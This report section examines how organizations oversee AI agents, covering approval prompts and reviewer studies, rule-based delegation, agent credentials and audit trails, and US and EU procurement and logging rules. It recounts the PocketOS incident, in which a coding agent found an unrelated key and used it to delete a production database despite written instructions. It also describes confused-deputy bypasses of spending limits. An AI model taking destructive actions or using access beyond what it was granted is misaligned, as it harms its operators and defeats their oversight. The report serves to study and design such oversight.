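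Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions, and the people who used the automated check may have differed from those who didn't.

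Reviewers have done much better in other experiments. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge twelve requests each, using one of four screens. Half the requests violated the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to object.

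| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

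Reviewers using the last screen stopped about 76% of unsafe requests, up from 45% with the first, but took twice as long. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information, and chance could explain the difference between the last two screens. Reviewers also wrongly refused 14% of legitimate requests, up from 8%. With 99 good payments for every bad one, those refusals could cost more than the reviewers' time.

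In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) simulated a day in which an assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far.

The frequency of bad requests may explain much of the difference between these results and Anthropic's. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were bad, as were more than a third in Yan's, and the participants' only task was to judge requests. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a session while trying to finish something else, which is closer to how most people work with agents. A finance manager who sees one bad payment in a hundred is in a similar position.

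Reviewers also notice some errors much more readily than others. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily found faults that made a check fail visibly, but when the code looked plausible and passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and were still highly confident. In accounts payable, a mismatch between an invoice and an order resembles the visible faults, while a forged change of bank details could pass every routine check. If reviewers mainly catch errors that software has already flagged, they add little to a rule that automatically blocks flagged payments.

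Many approval prompts give the reviewer little information about the action. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a user who approves a short command to run a setup script also approves whatever the script contains. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval.

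More information can also make reviewers overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people check an agent's work from a record of its steps. According to Hossain and colleagues, a redesigned record helped people find errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong. A firm therefore can't judge its reviewers by their confidence, which is another reason to test them with known errors.

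### Approval fatigue

People who see many confirmation prompts tend to accept them without scrutiny, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Anthropic and Perplexity named it a core weakness of human approval in their responses to a US government consultation. Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. The 97% alone could mean that nearly all the requests were safe. The comparison with plans is more informative because it shows that responses within the same product vary greatly with what users are asked to approve. Still, people reject plans for many reasons, some of which don't apply to permission prompts. A programmer may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, for example, but would have no such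 preference about a request to list the files in a folder.

Programmers' own accounts suggest that they check some permission requests more carefully than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Nearly half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were describing their own habits. But 77% said they look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a faster tool.

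With experience, some people replace approval with another form of supervision. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with about 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, and argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

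The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more skeptical reading, that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Even at a 9% interruption rate, users let more than nine turns in ten run. Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. When Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 of them, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also don't show how any one person changed, because people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

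The agent does some of the oversight itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Involving a person when the agent has recognized a problem may be a better use of her time than prompting her at every step, but it doesn't help with mistakes the agent doesn't notice.

Programming also suits supervision by interruption, because a programmer can usually test code and undo a bad change before anyone uses it. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agent actions through its developer interface were irreversible. A much larger share of a payment agent's actions would be irreversible, and a manager who interrupts it a minute after the bank has sent the money may be too late.

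### Approving plans, rules and exceptions

A person can approve an agent's plan once instead of approving each step. This lets her consider the purpose of the work, which she probably understands better than the individual commands. But she approves the plan before the agent has discovered what the work involves. For example, someone who approves a plan to "pay this week's matched invoices" can't tell from it that a supplier's bank details will change on Wednesday.

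Checking an agent's work at intervals can save time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places checks where they minimize the expected total time, including the time to find and repair mistakes. They then had 48 people supervise agents both with these checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

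Checking an agent's work at intervals can take less time than checking it after every step or only at the end. As a simplified example, suppose a task has thirty one-minute steps, each step has a 2% chance of going wrong and spoiling the steps after it, and each check takes a minute. If checks catch every mistake and repairs work the first time, a single check at the end adds about 9 minutes on average, including the repeated work. Checking every ten steps adds about 6 minutes, and checking every step adds about 31. The example assumes that the reviewer can repair the damage, so a firm should still put a check immediately before any step that it can't undo.

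Another option is to approve rules. Armesto and Kolb define a delegation envelope as the set of actions an institution has authorized in advance. An action is inside the envelope if it fits the task, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted method, and is within the agent's authority. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and must escalate or refrain outside it. In their example, an agent may rebook a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, but it must escalate an international trip or a larger increase.

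Because an agent often can't be certain that all four conditions hold, the institution can set a minimum joint probability, α(R), that rises with the severity R of the action. An invoice agent that is 97% sure might pay a $200 bill with a threshold of 95% but stop at a $40,000 bill with a threshold of 99.5%. The threshold protects the firm only if the agent's probability estimates are roughly accurate, since an overconfident agent would pass it too easily. Armesto and Kolb also point out that permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result, so the envelope needs rules about sequences of actions. They offer no data on how well any of this works.

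Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reach a similar position on philosophical grounds. They argue that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing overall patterns is too coarse to prevent harm that becomes visible only afterwards. They conclude that people should set rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, inspect what the agent did, and revise the rules. This requires more writing than delegating to a colleague, who picks up many unwritten expectations from training and conversation.

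An experiment by Yan gives some reason to doubt rules that users write themselves. Yan had 35 people set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Some of that difference arises because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action weren't asked about it. But the share of all excessive actions that the rule-writers blocked was still about 20 percentage points lower. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they didn't reliably save time once the time spent setting the rules was included.

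The "never" rules worked whenever people chose them, so the weakness was people's reluctance to commit to them. Yan deliberately recruited people from outside the software industry to manage everyday tasks, whereas an employer can have specialists write firmer rules for everyone. The result is therefore a poor guide to how a finance department with a written payment policy would do, though a department that chose "ask" for every difficult question would have the same problem.

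The remaining option is to let routine actions through and send people only the exceptions. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Microsoft favors this approach, with human review only for higher-impact or uncertain actions. The effect on costs can be large. In the earlier example, 20 of the 2,000 daily payments contain errors that would lose $5,000 each, and each review costs $20. Suppose an automated screen flags 100 payments, including 16 of the 20 errors. The table excludes the cost of the screen.

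| Who reviews what | Daily cost of review | Daily loss from missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews anything | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Reviewers who catch 80% see every payment | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Reviewers who catch 13.6% see every payment | $40,000 | $86,400 | $126,400 |
| Reviewers who catch 80% see flagged payments | $2,000 | $36,000 | $38,000 |
| Reviewers who catch 13.6% see flagged payments | $2,000 | $89,120 | $91,120 |

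Reviewing only the flagged payments costs less overall at either catch rate, because errors are sixteen times as common among them. Reviewers might also catch a larger share of the errors, since they would see errors more often and have more time for each payment. But nobody reviews the four errors the screen missed, and if one of them could lose $5 million instead of $5,000, the savings would disappear. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on.

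In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described screening by risk as the only approach claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, and found no product that used it. Anthropic's automated check now seems to be a fairly close example. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies. More than half said their teams' AI systems, which ranged from chatbots to process automation, could already act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. Some 87% wanted faster authorization, and 91% of that group also wanted approval and control to be more effective. These goals are compatible if much of the current review catches few problems.

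### Whether government can afford a human in the loop

Two US officials took different positions on human review at a conference in Washington in October 2026. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said his agency no longer had the staff or contract support to keep a person in the loop. He wanted agents to do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, a sound risk management framework, a well-analyzed and protected network, and continuous monitoring.

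Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, favored keeping humans in the loop. He argued that AI already threatens security measures that agencies had considered extremely safe. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because the person who hands over the gun remains responsible for what happens.

The two were partly answering different questions. Rojas was talking about what his agency can pay for, and Phogat about danger and responsibility. In the reported remarks, neither gave a figure for what review costs or how many errors it catches. Rojas's safeguards would be most effective against an agent that reaches systems it shouldn't. They would be less effective against an agent that wrongly rejects a farmer's application using only the access it is supposed to have, because nothing on the network would look unusual. Phogat's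 point about responsibility is reasonable, but making an official answer for an agent's decisions doesn't give that official time to read them.

GAO's 2003 objection to the defense office also applies here. A shortage of reviewers justifies examining fewer actions only if the expected losses from the unexamined actions are acceptable. If they aren't, the agency could hire more reviewers, buy better screening or give the agents less to do.

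## Agent identities, permissions and audit trails

When Rojas proposed doing without a person in the loop at the Agriculture Department, he asked for safeguards including minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Minimal privileges limit an agent in advance, so nobody has to be watching when it acts. The value of monitoring depends on what the agent's records contain and how soon somebody reads them.

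### One payment, from instruction to ledger

Suppose the finance director tells the invoice agent on Monday to pay the week's matched invoices. On Tuesday a $12,000 bill arrives from a packaging supplier. The agent logs in to the accounting system, completes the three-way match and proposes a payment. The firm's spending limits require both the department manager and the finance director to approve it. The bank then sends the money and returns a reference number, and the accounting system records the payment in the firm's permanent ledger of transactions.

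Nine months later, an auditor picks that entry and works backwards. The audit trail should let her do so without relying on anyone's memory.

| What the auditor needs to know | What the record has to contain |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted | The agent's own account, the session, and the versions of its model and instructions |
| Whose authority it had | The finance director's instruction and the payment policy in force that day |
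| What its permission scope was | The systems it could reach and its payment limit at the time |
| What evidence it used | The invoice, order, receipt and supplier record as they stood when it read them |
| What it did | The exact amount and bank account, the bank's reference number and the ledger entry |
| Who could have stopped it | The two approvers, and whoever could cancel the agent's access that day |

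Much of this list follows *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), which reviews 24 papers and standards and derives a minimum set of evidence for any action with outside effects. The paper doesn't list the agent's version separately, but an auditor needs it. If the vendor replaced the model in March and the firm rewrote the agent's instructions in April, the date of the first bad payment may show which change to reverse.

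Firms can easily lose the evidence as it stood when an agent acted. If the log only links to the supplier's current file and the supplier later changes banks, the auditor will see the new account number and can't tell whether the old payment went to the right account. Koch and Wellbrock suggest recording a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anybody alters the data. A hash can confirm that a saved copy is genuine but can't recreate it, so the firm must keep the copy too.

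In one of Koch and Wellbrock's examples, a purchasing agent waits for and receives approval, but the log contains only an approval code, with no link to the person who gave it. Even if the purchase was proper, the firm can't prove it.

### Borrowed logins, broad keys and handoffs

Accounting systems are generally designed for each login to belong to one person. If a clerk lets an AI agent use her login, the ledger shows her name on the agent's payments as well as her own. Separation of duties can also fail, because the software typically enforces it by comparing account names. An agent with both the clerk's and the manager's logins could prepare and approve the same payment, and the record would attribute the two steps to different people.

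The firm can fix the audit trail by giving the agent its own account and naming both the agent and the person it acts for in every entry. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents, distinguishes the person, the service account whose credentials the agent uses, and the agent session. A separate account also makes the agent easier to stop, since the firm can cancel its access without locking that person out. But an agent with an administrator's rights can do as much damage from its own account as it could from someone else's.

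Errico says excessive rights are common. His examples include a calendar tool with administrator rights over a company's whole workspace, and a program that only reads a database but has permission to change it. People grant broad access partly because it works the first time. Narrow access fails whenever the task needs something nobody foresaw, and the invoice agent may then wait a day for permission to read the warehouse's delivery records. A firm that takes a week to answer such requests will probably end up granting broad access.

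Short-lived credentials reduce the risk from copies left in files or stolen, because they expire after minutes or hours. The agent must then request new ones from a system that can check whether the task still justifies them. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 attack on Railway, a cloud-hosting company. The attacker obtained and decrypted stored customer settings, which often include passwords and keys, from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Any stolen key that expired within the hour would have been of little use, while a permanent one would have worked until its owner replaced it.

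Expiry gives much less protection against an agent that misuses a credential while it is still valid. To stop that, the firm needs to revoke the credential, or cancel it early. At 2,000 payments over an eight-hour day, the invoice agent makes about four a minute. If the firm takes 40 minutes to notice a fault and cancel the agent's access, about 170 payments go out first. Some systems check only a credential's expiry time, so they keep accepting a cancelled one until it expires. That could let through about 60 more payments with a 15-minute credential, or the rest of the day's payments with one that lasts all day.

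Handoffs between agents can also obscure who requested an action and let an agent exceed its limits. The invoice agent might ask a second agent to check a supplier's bank details and a third to send the money. If the third agent logs only its own name, its log won't show an auditor who requested the payment. The invoice agent can also bypass its $500 limit if the payment agent may send up to $50,000 and accepts requests from any agent. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, because a program with more authority acts for a party that has less.

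One remedy is to pass limited authority along with the request. Each agent in the chain receives a credential that names everyone before it, back to the finance director, permits no more than the previous credential did, and stops working if anybody cancels an earlier one. The payment agent then cannot exceed the $500 limit when it works for the invoice agent.

Permission checks usually cover one action at a time, so they can miss a series of permitted steps that adds up to a forbidden result. Errico's specification calls for a system that records what the agent has already read, compares each new action with the user's request, and suspends the action when the evidence is unclear. This requires much more judgment from the software than checking a spending limit does.

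### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder Jer Crane, describes an incident on April 24, 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from Railway.

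The agent looked for a key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete storage. The agent used a single command to delete the company's production database, which held the live data its customers depended on. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds.

The backups seemed to be gone too. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deleted its backups, and the newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

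*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account of the incident for Railway, reports that the customer eventually got all its data back. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that Crane confirmed his recent data had been recovered. Some critics online told him he had given the agent too much access, and he replied that he hadn't given it access and that the agent had found it.

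Crane complained that every Railway key was effectively all-powerful. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a key to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, but that Crane's key covered his entire account. He conceded that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

Abdelwahab seems to be right that narrower keys existed, but they might not have helped. As he describes them, they are limited by environment, not by operation. If Crane needed to manage domains for the live system, a key limited to the live environment could presumably still have deleted the live database. A key limited to domain operations would have been safe, and Crane was asking for that kind of limit.

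Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours so that customers could undo mistakes, but volumes deleted through its API, the interface that programs use, were erased immediately. Another customer lost a volume this way on April 13, according to the Railway support thread *Postgress volume lost*, in which an employee explained that the deletion was permanent and that the documentation had warned of this. On May 1, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the 48-hour delay now also covered the API.

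| Control | Likely effect on the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|
| Written instructions against destructive commands | None, since they were in place and the agent ignored them |
| A separate identity for the agent | None by itself, since the agent used a key it had found |
| A key limited to domain operations | Prevents it |
| A key that expired after the domain work | Prevents it, if the work was over |
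| Confirmation that an agent can't complete | Prevents it, if the person refuses |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | Makes it reversible |
| Backups stored elsewhere that the customer can restore | Limits the loss to data since the last backup |
| A log of requests | Records it |

Abdelwahab explains that Railway's system treated the agent's command like one from a person or an automated script, because the key was valid. Railway's record would presumably have shown which key deleted which volume, but not that an AI agent was responsible.

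Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Because the agent wrote this afterwards, in answer to his question, it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A list of the files it opened and the commands it ran would be better evidence.

A newer model made a similar mistake three months later. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived keys, a fixed list of tools and access only to projects the user selects. An agent using this connection could still choose the wrong project among those the user allowed, so Abdelwahab's conclusion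 that it can't go rogue is too strong, and the 48-hour delay remains useful.

### Connecting an agent to a legal person

Railway could verify that the key permitted the deletion, but it had no way to tell whether anyone with authority at PocketOS wanted the database deleted. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of the technical standards for agents. Those standards can establish that an agent exists and has access to a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted its authority.

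Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. A registry would attach each agent to an identified legal person, such as a company. Cryptography would bind the agent to a set of machine-readable legal terms, and software would check each action against those terms and current law. The responsible person could revoke the agent's authority. For example, a bank receiving a payment request from the invoice agent could look up which company answers for it, see that it may pay only up to $500 on its own, and refuse anything larger.

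The proposal depends on other organizations taking part. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and leave its empirical validation as an open question. The proposal would have helped in the PocketOS case only if Railway had recognized that the command came from an agent, and an unregistered agent with a valid key looks like any other program. For payments inside one firm, an ordinary agent account with a named owner probably provides most of the benefit. A registry is more useful when agents from different companies deal with each other and neither side can see the other's records.

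### What the rules require

In the United States, the main rules for the invoice agent concern accounting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires managers of public companies to assess each year whether their internal controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give its own opinion. These controls must provide reasonable assurance that the company records transactions accurately and spends money only as management has authorized.

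The Act doesn't prescribe a format for agents' logs, and it lets management authorize payments by a general rule instead of approving each one. But a company will struggle to show that it authorized a payment if the ledger names a clerk who never saw it. A single $12,000 payment rarely matters to a large company's accounts, but an agent that makes all the payments can repeat the same error thousands of times under one faulty permission, and the total may well matter.

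*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for certain biometric systems, where they must include the time of each use and the people who verified the results. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other high-risk systems should record.

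Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires developers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months would be short for a financial audit, because auditors often test a year's payments after the year has ended. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

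None of these logging duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act's *Article 113* delayed their start for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, they now start on August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. By then, only one standard for high-risk systems had come out, on quality management.

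The invoice agent would probably fall outside these duties even after 2027. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, and paying suppliers resembles none of them. An agent that screened job applicants would probably be subject to the duties, because screening is an employment use.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Koch and Wellbrock describe it as extending NIST's earlier risk guidance to agents' identity, authorization and protocols. They find that NIST's frameworks, like those of the international standards body ISO, set out what an organization should govern but not where a running system should check an approval limit or what evidence it should save. A firm that follows the guidance still has to design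 those parts itself.

### Whether anyone reads the logs

Whether a firm's logs amount to oversight depends on who reads them and when. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for six months and monitor their systems, but it sets no deadline for reading an entry. Suppose each of the invoice agent's 2,000 daily payments generates 50 log entries. At five seconds per entry, reading them all would take about 139 hours a day, or the full-time work of about 17 people.

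Reviewing a sample is more realistic. If 20 of the day's 2,000 payments are wrong and a reviewer examines 20 at random, she has about an 18% chance of finding at least one error, assuming she recognizes errors when she sees them. If she examines 200, her chance rises to about 88%. She would soon learn roughly how many mistakes the agent makes, which would help the firm decide whether to raise the agent's limit. But even examining 200 payments a day, she would miss an average of 18 of the 20 bad ones.

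Software can check every log entry but may miss what an entry means. Errico notes that conventional security monitoring records events after they happen, and records only that a program made a request, not that an agent emailed customer data to a stranger. Detection can also be slow even when people and software work together. In the October attack on Railway, engineers became aware of the intruder six and a half hours after the first break-in.

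The delay before somebody reads a log matters most when the action is irreversible. A weekly review is fast enough to correct an overpayment to a regular supplier, but an hour may be too long after a transfer to a thief. At PocketOS, nobody could have read a log fast enough to stop a nine-second deletion, but if deletions had been delayed by 48 hours, a daily check would have been enough to save the data. Logs can therefore serve as oversight for actions that a firm can still undo when somebody reads them, and a firm can make more actions reversible by delaying when they take effect.

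Koch and Wellbrock propose that software enforce a rule before an action takes place if it can observe the event in time, the rule is clear enough to apply automatically, and stepping in wouldn't defeat the task. A ban on paying unapproved suppliers meets all three conditions, so a firm that only logs such payments is using a weaker control than it could. A requirement to treat suppliers fairly is better left to human review and periodic audits, because people disagree about what it means.

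Even a complete log that shows a manager clicked "approve" after nine seconds can't show what she understood. It can list the documents an agent opened, but not which of them affected its decision. Anyone with sufficient access may be able to alter the log, which is why Errico wants tamper-evident receipts for each action. It also has no entries for an agent that an employee runs through a private account.

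Surveys provide little evidence of how many organizations could trace an agent's actions. In a survey by Rubrik, an AI security company, 86% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders expected agents to outpace their organization's safeguards within a year, Information Age reports. A similar share thought the manual oversight that agents needed outweighed the efficiency they added. Rubrik has a commercial interest in such worries, and neither question measures whether a firm can trace what its agents do. A firm could test this by choosing fifty agent actions at random and counting how many it can match, within a day, to the agent, the person who authorized it and the evidence it used.

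## Procurement and permission to operate

An organization that rents an agent can trace the agent's actions only if the supplier's software records them, and the best time to demand those records is before signing the contract. Purchasing rules therefore help determine how closely anyone can supervise the agent later. Following them also takes time, and in the US government several officials must agree before an agent handles its first real case.

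### From wanting an agent to running one

Suppose a US agency wants an agent to check its contractors' invoices and pay the small ones on its own. The agency's staff start with market research, describing the task and finding out who sells something suitable. They may then buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates standing contracts that other agencies can order from. Price is sometimes only a minor obstacle. Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that Anthropic's $1-per-user offer to agencies would run until October 31.

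| Step | What the agency has to settle | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Market research | Whether a product fits the task | The office that wants the agent |
| Contract | Price, data rights, logs and notice of changes | The contracting officer or the chief information officer |
| Cloud security authorization | Whether the supplier's service protects federal data | FedRAMP |
| Authority to operate | Whether to accept the risk of running this agent, with these permissions, on the agency's systems | A senior official at the agency |
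| Renewal after a model changes | Whether the earlier approvals still hold | The contracting officer, FedRAMP or the senior official |

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, reviews a cloud service once so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the whole review. Each agency still decides whether to grant authority to operate, and the official who signs it accepts the remaining risk. FedRAMP can establish that a supplier encrypts its data and keeps backups, but the agency decides whether an AI agent may write to its ledger. A similar review might have questioned how Railway handled backups before PocketOS lost its database, but it probably wouldn't have found the overly powerful key in PocketOS's own files.

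FedRAMP has become much faster. Authorizations took over a year on average when the White House ordered an overhaul in mid-2024, according to GSA (2025). By August 2025, GSA estimated the time at about five weeks (Nextgov/FCW, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025). For its older review process, FedRAMP (2025) measured 30 days or less from submission to authorization. That figure excludes the time a supplier spends preparing its submission, and the agency still has to grant its own authority to operate. But in a 2025 pilot of a more automated process, FedRAMP finished reviewing only 13 of the 26 complete submissions it received, partly because of unexpected demand and partly because of a six-week government shutdown (FedRAMP, *20x Phase 1 Recap*).

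If an invoice agent would save an agency $10,000 a week, waiting five weeks for authorization costs $50,000 and waiting a year costs $520,000. The longer wait would be justified only if the longer review prevented losses that the shorter one lets through. Much of the old delay was probably queueing, since FedRAMP had a large backlog and later eliminated it. But FedRAMP also changed how it reviews services, so some of the time saved may have come from examining them less closely. Comparing later security incidents at services authorized before and after the change would help show whether the reviews became less thorough.

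### Three White House memos

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to buy technology. Three of its memos apply when an agency buys an AI agent, but only one has much bearing on how independently the agent may work.

Memo M-25-22, from April 2025, covers the purchase of AI. It requires agencies to guard against dependence on one supplier, prefer American AI, and keep suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. Other parts are more relevant to autonomy, because the memo also asks for continuing performance tests and for notice before a supplier adds new AI features. For example, an agency that bought a system to summarize invoices would want to know before an update allowed it to pay them. A companion memo, M-25-21, adds safeguards for high-impact uses.

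Memo M-26-04, from December 2025, mostly concerns the content of model output. It implements an executive order that allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. These principles do not address mistaken actions by an agent, such as paying the wrong company. The memo does, however, require agencies to obtain the supplier's acceptable use policy, which may forbid a use the agency had planned.

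The newest of the three, M-26-10, never mentions AI. Vought (2026), in *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology*, reminded large civilian agencies that by law their chief information officer must review and approve a technology contract before they sign it. OMB asked for monthly lists, from May to October 2026, of the contracts those officers approved personally and of any their deputies approved that supported online services for the public. A contract for a back-office system that paid invoices might therefore have gone unlisted, unlike one for a system that handled farmers' applications online.

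Agencies must also get suppliers to disclose prices and usage rates, and share the figures across government. This could reveal that one agency pays twice as much as another for the same agent, but not whether either agency lets the agent act without approval. OMB could learn that by adding a question about the degree of delegation to the reports it already collects, though chief information officers might first have to find out themselves.

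### The GSA clause

GSA has written the most detailed federal contract terms for AI so far. It published a draft clause in March 2026 and a revised one in June, and received more than 75 comments on the revision. The final version took effect on October 19. GSA issued it as a class deviation, an exception to its own regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Officials may also add it to existing contracts.

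GSA's AI contract clause applies when the government buys a product that has a language model as a material feature and uses that model to handle government data. The clause expressly covers agents, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley. It doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. For example, a company that sold GSA an agent to pay bills would have to comply, but an accounting firm that used an agent to prepare its own bills to GSA would not.

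GSA changed the terms considerably between drafts. The table draws on the two accounts of the final clause and on summaries of the earlier drafts by another law firm, Crowell & Moring, in *AI for Government* and *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending use | Allowed if the supplier breaks the rules | Allowed until the supplier fixes performance problems | Allowed at any time |
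| Cost of removing the AI after termination for cause | Supplier pays reasonable costs | Supplier's share capped | Supplier pays at most 25% of the order's value |
| Political content | "Unbiased AI principles" | "Unbiased AI principles" | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
| Foreign AI | Banned | American AI preferred | Foreign-control terms don't pass down to fully open models |
| Subcontractors | Prime contractor answers for them | Duties depend on their role | Duties apply if they handle government data |

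None of these terms sets how much an agent may do on its own. The right to suspend use comes closest, because the agency can stop an agent without first proving that the supplier breached the contract. To use that right, the agency needs to know that something is wrong and have another way to do the work. An agency that has let its payment clerks go will hesitate to switch off the agent that replaced them.

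Suppliers must also tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails or makes the model less accurate. Zava (2026), a blogger on AI operations, points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the seven days start when the supplier identifies the change. An agent that pays 2,000 invoices each working day could pay 10,000 in that week, plus any it paid between the change and the supplier noticing it. The deadline is therefore more useful for finding past errors than for preventing new ones.

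The 25% cap limits what a supplier pays toward removing its system if the government terminates the contract for cause. On a $2 million order, the supplier would owe at most $500,000. If removal cost $800,000, the agency would have to cover the remaining $300,000. The agency therefore has a reason to consider removal before it connects the agent to all its systems.

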